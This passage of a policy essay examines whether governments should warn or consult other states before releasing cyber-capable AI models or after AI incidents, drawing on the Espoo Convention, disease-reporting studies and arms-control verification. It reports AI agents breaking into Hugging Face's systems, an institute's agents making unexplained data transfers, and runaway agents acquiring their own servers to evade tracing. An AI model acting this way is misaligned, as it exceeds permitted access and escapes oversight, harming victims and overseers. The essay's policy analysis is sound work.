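The test of likely impact works better here than it did for Hinkley Point C, because the company can run its model against a copy of a hospital network and count how often it gets in, while nobody can run a reactor to see whether it melts down. The result shows what the model can do, but not how many criminals will download it or how well Estonia's real networks will resist. France could therefore still claim that serious harm was unlikely, unless the test result itself triggered the duty.

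France must next notify the affected states. These include Estonia and nearly every other party to the Convention, since they all use the software the model can attack. Kenya is affected too, but it has no rights under the Convention. The deadline is also a problem, because France only has to notify other parties by the time it informs its own public. The public may first hear of a model on the day the company launches it, so notifying Estonia that morning would arguably meet the deadline.

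The step on alternatives holds up best, because the French company has several:

- keep the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off users
- give it first to people who maintain important software, as Anthropic did
- release a version that refuses to write attacks
- wait until maintainers have repaired the worst flaws

Estonia could comment usefully on each of these. It might ask that the maintainers of its identity-card software get the model a month before everyone else, which the company could arrange with little difficulty. Lithuania asked for much more when it wanted Belarus to reconsider the site of a nuclear power station.

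Public comment would only partly work for AI. Giving Estonians the same opportunity to comment as the French achieves little if the French public has no say in model releases. Officials could publish a summary of the risks and let anyone reply, but they could not publish the full test file, because it might show attackers which methods work.

The procedure fails most seriously at the final decision, because the Espoo Convention is designed for cases where a government must grant or refuse a permit. If the company needs no permit to put its model online, Estonia has no official decision to influence. France would first have to create an approval procedure for such models.

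Even then, the duty to monitor a project after approval would help only if the company kept control of the model. Anthropic could suspend Mythos 5 within a day because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, the company cannot recall it, whatever governments agree in talks about reducing the harm.

### Does every country have to be consulted?

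France could notify every state about a model like this without consulting each one. This would address the easiest objection, which also came up in the Prunéřov case, that the hazard affects every state and France could not hold talks with them all. France could send one notice through an international body, as states do for nuclear accidents. A smaller group of safety institutes could then test the model and question the company on behalf of the rest.

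Most countries have no institute, so they would depend on others to ask the right questions. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional institutes to support such countries. Britain also has experience to share. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that many governments took an interest in its test of Mythos, and that it planned to publish testing advice in July. A shared testing method would also address the concern, reported by CEPA, that developers could face overlapping tests under conflicting national standards.

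### Secrets, attackers and delay

Governments and companies may fear that a notice would reveal trade secrets or show attackers what is possible. The first fear is exaggerated, because a notice can describe what a model does without explaining how the company trained it. Anthropic publicly described what Mythos could do while keeping most of the software flaws the model had found secret. For many of the unrepaired flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document, but it can later prove that the company had the document when it published the hash.

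The fear that notice would help attackers is more serious. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored hacking, and under a universal duty each of them would receive the notice. They would learn little beyond what a public launch would later reveal, but they would learn it sooner. They could use the time to try to steal the model, or to exploit flaws they already knew about before anyone repaired them. A sensible notice would therefore go out only after the developer had secured the model, and would omit the details of unrepaired flaws, which should go to the software's maintainers instead.

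Secrecy may also gain less time than it seems to. The Next Web reports that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unaided and turning it into an attack, but the result suggests that some of these abilities are already spreading.

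Consultation would also have to be much faster than it is under Espoo. Espoo comment periods can last for months, and Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in under five months, so a developer that repeated the procedure for each version would fall behind. Governments could reserve consultation for the first model to pass a given test, and ask only for a brief notice when a later version was no more dangerous. The British test of GPT-6 Astra shows that foreign experts can examine a model before its release without an Espoo-length procedure. But they need to start early because, as eWeek points out, an institute that sees a model only after launch has missed the period when the developer could still change the safeguards.

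A fixed consultation period would protect both sides. The 30 days in the draft from *If Anyone Builds It* would be a reasonable starting point if extensions were limited. A government that missed the deadline would lose its chance to comment, and the company would know when it could release the model.

### What a government can do without a veto

Estonia could not stop the French company, and the Bystroe and Ostrovets disputes suggest that a determined government can ignore a neighbour's objections. A sceptic might conclude that prior notice would give Estonia more time to worry but little else.

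The comparison with Ostrovets is misleading, because the danger from a power station depends almost entirely on how its owner builds and runs it. The danger from a hacking model also depends on how secure the software it attacks is, which the affected country can partly control. In 2026 most European complaints were about access to information and testing rather than the lack of a power to block Mythos. Britain had no veto either, but it could act on what its institute found.

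Early notice can therefore be useful even if the developer rejects every comment. Software maintainers could look for flaws before attackers had the same tool, and governments could install the fixes, disconnect old equipment and assign more staff to watch for attacks. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and the maintainers fixed both before the announcement.

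A few weeks may not be enough. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing the many flaws its models find. A longer warning does not help a volunteer who maintains a program alone and receives 200 reports in a week unless someone also provides money or staff. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. Some of its partners now also use the model to write repairs.

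A repair also protects only the people who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so publishing a repair can temporarily put slower users at greater risk. Rich countries with well-staffed agencies would probably install most repairs within days. A Kenyan hospital might need months, and it might own a scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. The most useful part of the notice for that hospital would be a plain instruction to disconnect the scanner from the network before the model is released.

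The choice of who gets early access matters just as much. The partners Anthropic named in April were mostly large American companies whose products are used worldwide, so their repairs also helped people in other countries. They had less reason to examine a tax system written for one small country. On 6 October, Anthropic widened access by letting security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. Under a duty to consult, a government could name the programs its country depends on and ask that their maintainers get access before the launch.

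## Why governments warn or stay silent, and how AI changes it

A legal duty is only one of the things governments consider when deciding whether to warn other countries. In 2024 Russia warned the United States before firing a missile that no agreement covered. In 2019 the WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak from its own monitoring, although the International Health Regulations required China to report it. Governments also weigh how a warning could harm them against what might happen if they said nothing and other countries found out.

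### A formula for the choice

A government has reason to warn if

*qR* + *B* > *D*

Here *q* is the chance that others detect the event and trace it to its source, *R* is what the government loses if it is caught concealing the event, *B* is the help it gains by warning, and *D* is what it loses by disclosing. The formula and the numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose R is 10, B is 1 and D is 4. The government warns only if 10q + 1 is greater than 4, so q must exceed 0.3. In general, q must exceed (D − B)/R.

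| Situation | R | B | D | The government warns if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Disclosure costs twice as much | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Disclosure costs half as much | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Warning brings three times as much help | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Getting caught costs three times as much | 30 | 1 | 4 | 0.1 |

With these numbers, halving the harm from disclosure (D) has the same effect as tripling the penalty for getting caught (R). If D exceeds R plus B, the government stays silent even when discovery is certain. A treaty mainly raises R, by making silence a breach of the law. It can also lower D, since a notice that every country sends routinely looks less like a confession.

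The formula fits several earlier cases. Moscow reported the accident on the submarine K-219 when American forces were likely to see it anyway (a high q). No government admitted releasing the ruthenium-106, because nobody could prove where it came from (a low q). South Africa reported Omicron but suffered a high D when other countries closed their borders.

### What happened when the incentives changed

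Disease reports offer a rare test of these ideas. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines how 54 African countries reported meningitis to the WHO before and after two policy changes.

The first change gave countries more reason not to report cases. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia made vaccination compulsory for pilgrims. Its officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so a country that reported cases risked making the journey harder for its own citizens. Compared with the earlier trend, a further 5.0% of the 54 countries, or nearly three, stopped reporting cases each year.

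In 1996 a new international scheme began supplying subsidised vaccines to countries that could show they had an epidemic. This raised the benefit of reporting, and the trend reversed, with 6.2% more of the countries reporting each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, showed no similar changes.

The chance of detection seems to have mattered too. Reporting fell much less in the 21 countries of the "meningitis belt", which have such a long history of outbreaks that few people would have believed a government that claimed to have none.

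Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that this kind of study cannot prove cause and effect. The WHO also standardised meningitis reporting when the vaccine scheme began, which probably explains part of the recovery. But the larger rise came outside the belt, where better procedures should have helped less.

*Concealing Disease*, which analyses outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, also suggests that incentives matter. It finds that governments reported late partly because they were unwilling to report, not only because they lacked the means. They had a lot to lose. For example, hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the SARS epidemic, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*.

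### Officials who do not know, or do not pass it on

The formula treats a government as a single person who knows the facts, so it cannot explain a delay like the Medicare one, where OpenAI took weeks to find the intrusion and an agency then took days to tell the Prime Minister's office.

Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, asked 56 outbreak investigators in 19 countries and territories what stops reports from moving upwards. Half said staff shortages had a high impact, 43% said the same of fear of punishment or blame, 39% of pressure not to report, and 36% of a lack of authority to report. One interviewee described a province that blocked news of an unusual outbreak because the head of the local hospital would have been in trouble. A report of another outbreak reached the health ministry only because a doctor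 knew somebody there.

The survey was small, and its respondents chose to take part, so the percentages are rough. But they suggest that a national government can fail to warn other countries without deciding to stay silent. The risks to the person who decides may also differ from the risks to the country as a whole. For example, a warning might benefit the country but end a hospital director's career.

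News of an AI incident would have to go through at least as many steps. An engineer might tell the company's lawyers, who tell a regulator, who tells the foreign ministry, which tells the affected state. If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, the warning gets through only about 41% of the time.

Threatening the people at the bottom of such a chain does little to make them report. Only 20% of the investigators thought punishing people who fail to report had a high impact, compared with 45% for rewarding those who do and 71% for training in what to report and how. For AI, a short standard form and a named person in each office might therefore achieve more than heavier fines.

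### The evidence sits in the developer's logs

Radiation that crosses a border carries evidence of its source, as the Swedish air filters showed in 1986. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may leave traces there, but the developer's computers hold the records of which model it was, who ran it and what they asked it to do.

For AI, it therefore helps to split q into the chance that somebody notices the event and the chance that they can then trace it. If victims notice half of all intrusions and trace half of those, q is 0.25, and the government in the first row of the table stays silent. If they can trace 70% of the intrusions they notice, q rises to 0.35 and the government warns.

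The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that a victim can detect an attack by an AI agent without being able to trace it to a particular model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agent carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face knew that the intruder was an AI agent and could describe how it got in and moved through its systems, but did not know which model was behind it. The public learned that from OpenAI. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who asked OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case.

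Tracing may also get harder with time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, argues that investigators can at first connect a runaway agent to the company that built it, but that the connection weakens as the agent acquires its own servers and accounts. A government unsure whether to warn might therefore find silence safer the longer it waits, even as the danger to everyone else grows, which is a strong argument for short deadlines for warning.

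### Could other countries monitor the chips?

Governments could depend less on developers by monitoring the computing power that AI needs. Researchers have proposed that inspectors track advanced chips from the factory to the data centre and check how the chips are used there. Most of these proposals aim to enforce limits on AI development, but the inspectors' records could also help show where an incident began.

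The difficulty is finding every chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, and it could link 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any site with more than 16 of these chips. The smallest site that satellites can reliably detect is therefore more than 600 times the treaty's threshold.

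*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a government could hide a data centre more easily by disguising it as an ordinary industrial building than by putting it on the seabed, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says developers are getting better at spreading training across many small sites, which makes inspections for hidden clusters less useful.

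Monitoring chips would help even less with an incident like the one in 2026. The world already knew that OpenAI had large data centres, but nobody outside the company could see that one agent among billions of runs had entered an Australian website. Inspectors would have needed the company's logs or a very detailed record of what its chips were doing.

Potential victims and the organisations that run agents can both do more for themselves by watching their own networks. Britain's AI Security Institute caught its own agents this way on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). It published its findings on 4 August. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack (2026) concluded that the guardrails the company uses for its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.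 The company evidently was not using those guardrails where it tested its most capable models.

### When the company knows and the government does not

A government can't properly decide whether to warn other states about a hazard if its companies haven't reported it, and incident reporting laws are meant to fill that gap. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes stricter rules than those now in force. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write down why it believes the model does not threaten national security. It might claim that the model cannot help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. Anything that later weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell the government within 24 hours of discovering it.

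This trigger doesn't require harm, and the company has to define it before it has anything to hide. But the proposal covers only models that are already public. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, compared the incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute, and notes that all of them happened in tests with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions. Ortega's rule would have covered none of them. Ortega accepts that companies could write the same document for models they use internally, and after 2026 those documents look more important than the ones for public models.

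Like most existing laws, the proposal does not inform the affected state. It gives the facts only to officials, who then have to make the calculation in the formula. But it weakens ignorance as an excuse under *Corfu Channel* and increases the number of people who could reveal a cover-up.

Companies, too, may keep quiet if they expect punishment. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that few systems are effective for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because the two aims require opposite designs. American aviation separates the aims by letting pilots and others report safety problems to NASA, the space agency, which does not regulate airlines. NASA keeps their names secret and can offer some protection from liability.

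An AI version of aviation's near-miss reporting system could collect reports of near misses that companies would never admit to a regulator. But anonymity would be much harder to preserve than in aviation, which has thousands of pilots. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the technical details in a report would often identify the company.

Employees are another source of information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Rewards of this size could persuade an engineer who knows about a hidden AI accident to report it, but they would work less well in countries where speaking out is dangerous. *Is the reporting timeliness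 gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found that countries' delays in reporting outbreaks were associated with the state of civil liberties there. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may be able to notice that something has gone wrong.

Outside evaluators who work inside the company would not have to wait for a tip. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes that an international body supply similar auditors for AI companies. An auditor who could read the logs would raise q more than any satellite could. But the American government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, so it would be unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors in the company's offices. Domestic evaluators are more realistic, but they would help an affected state only if they were allowed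 to speak to it.

### What a notice gives away

A notice about an AI incident may reveal what an unreleased model can do, where a country's computers are vulnerable, or how its armed forces use AI. Governments face the same problem when they negotiate limits on weapons.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an arms agreement has to be open enough to expose cheating, but not so open that it helps an enemy to attack. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even though, in their account, it was not hiding banned weapons. It feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. They find the same problem in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. Those arms races and the Iraqi case account for almost 40% of the world's arming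 in the past two centuries.

The great powers did manage to limit battleships and other large warships between the wars, because spies could count the ships without inspections. Agreements are easier when outsiders can check compliance from a distance, which is hard to do with AI.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) looked for the same pattern across 24 military technologies, comparing how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and businesses use each technology. When the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, inspectors need so much access that they would also learn secrets the inspected state wants to protect. The five technologies in this "dead zone" are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Nearly all attempts to limit them failed. The one exception, the Biological Weapons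 Convention, has serious verification problems.

Frontier AI appears to belong in the dead zone, since the same model can write software for a bank or attack one. This is a bigger problem for a treaty that limits AI than for a duty to warn. An arms inspector needs to establish that nothing forbidden is happening anywhere on a site, whereas a warning describes one event, and the government that sends it chooses what to leave out. Governments risk the most by disclosing incidents that involve military or intelligence systems, because even a system's existence may be secret.

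A neutral body could reduce that drawback by receiving sensitive reports and passing on only what the recipients need to protect themselves. There is some evidence from the nuclear field that this works. Governments often know about another country's secret nuclear activities but keep quiet to protect their spies and methods. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that when the IAEA became better at protecting such intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

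For AI, the informant might be the state of origin or a third country whose intelligence agency had noticed an intrusion. Either could give the relay body the full technical file, and the body could issue a short alert without naming its source. Carnegie and Carson also warn that governments with good intelligence gain quiet influence by choosing what to share, while everyone else has to trust a body whose evidence they can't see. It would be hard to find a body that both Washington and Beijing trusted with a file on their best models. NASA can act as a neutral party in aviation because it and the aviation regulator belong to the same government, but there is no authority over both the United States and China.

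### Warning to avoid retaliation

So far, a better chance of tracing an incident has only helped. But a victim may identify the right country and still not know whether anyone ordered the intrusion, as in the example of the Chinese port. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that confident attribution may become impossible, and that AI could turn a minor crisis into a war without the usual intermediate steps.

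This danger gives the state of origin another reason to warn. If the United States expects China to retaliate for what looks like an American cyberattack, an early explanation could prevent serious harm to the United States. The avoided harm counts toward B. If B rises from 1 to 4 in the starting example, it equals the cost of disclosure, and the government warns even if the chance of detection is tiny.

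The benefit disappears if the other side does not believe the explanation. Besides sending details that the victim can check, the state of origin could ask an outside evaluator to confirm from the logs that the incident resulted from a failed test, not an order from an intelligence agency. But a rival might suspect an evaluator from that state of covering for its government, and the logs could be forged.

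### Sparing the honest reporter

A country that reports promptly could also receive something in return. The meningitis scheme did this well by giving vaccines only to countries that produced the figures, and it has distributed close to 30 million doses. An AI agreement could similarly offer an emergency technical team, or early access to software fixes, to any government that reports an incident.

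Offering help in return for reports would work better for affected states than for states of origin. A country with a meningitis epidemic needs vaccines, but the United States and China already have the engineers and models needed to respond to an AI accident, so they would gain little help by reporting one. The country that needs help is usually the one whose hospital or power grid the agent has entered. A reward could encourage that country to report an intrusion it might prefer to hide, and several such reports might reveal which model was responsible.

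For states of origin, reducing the harm they face from disclosing an incident matters more. Other governments could promise not to use a prompt notice as grounds for new export controls, bans on a company's products or other sanctions. The state of origin would still have to help repair the damage, and a government that concealed an incident would lose this protection.

Two problems would remain. A state could launch an attack and then report it as an accident, so the protection would have to lapse if later evidence contradicted the notice. Governments would also find the promise hardest to keep when it mattered most. A similar rule in the International Health Regulations did not prevent the flight bans on South Africa. If a foreign company reported that it had lost control of a model, ministers elsewhere would face immediate demands to block its products, and doing so might be right for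 a few days. A workable rule would allow short protective measures but require governments to justify them publicly and lift them once the danger had passed.
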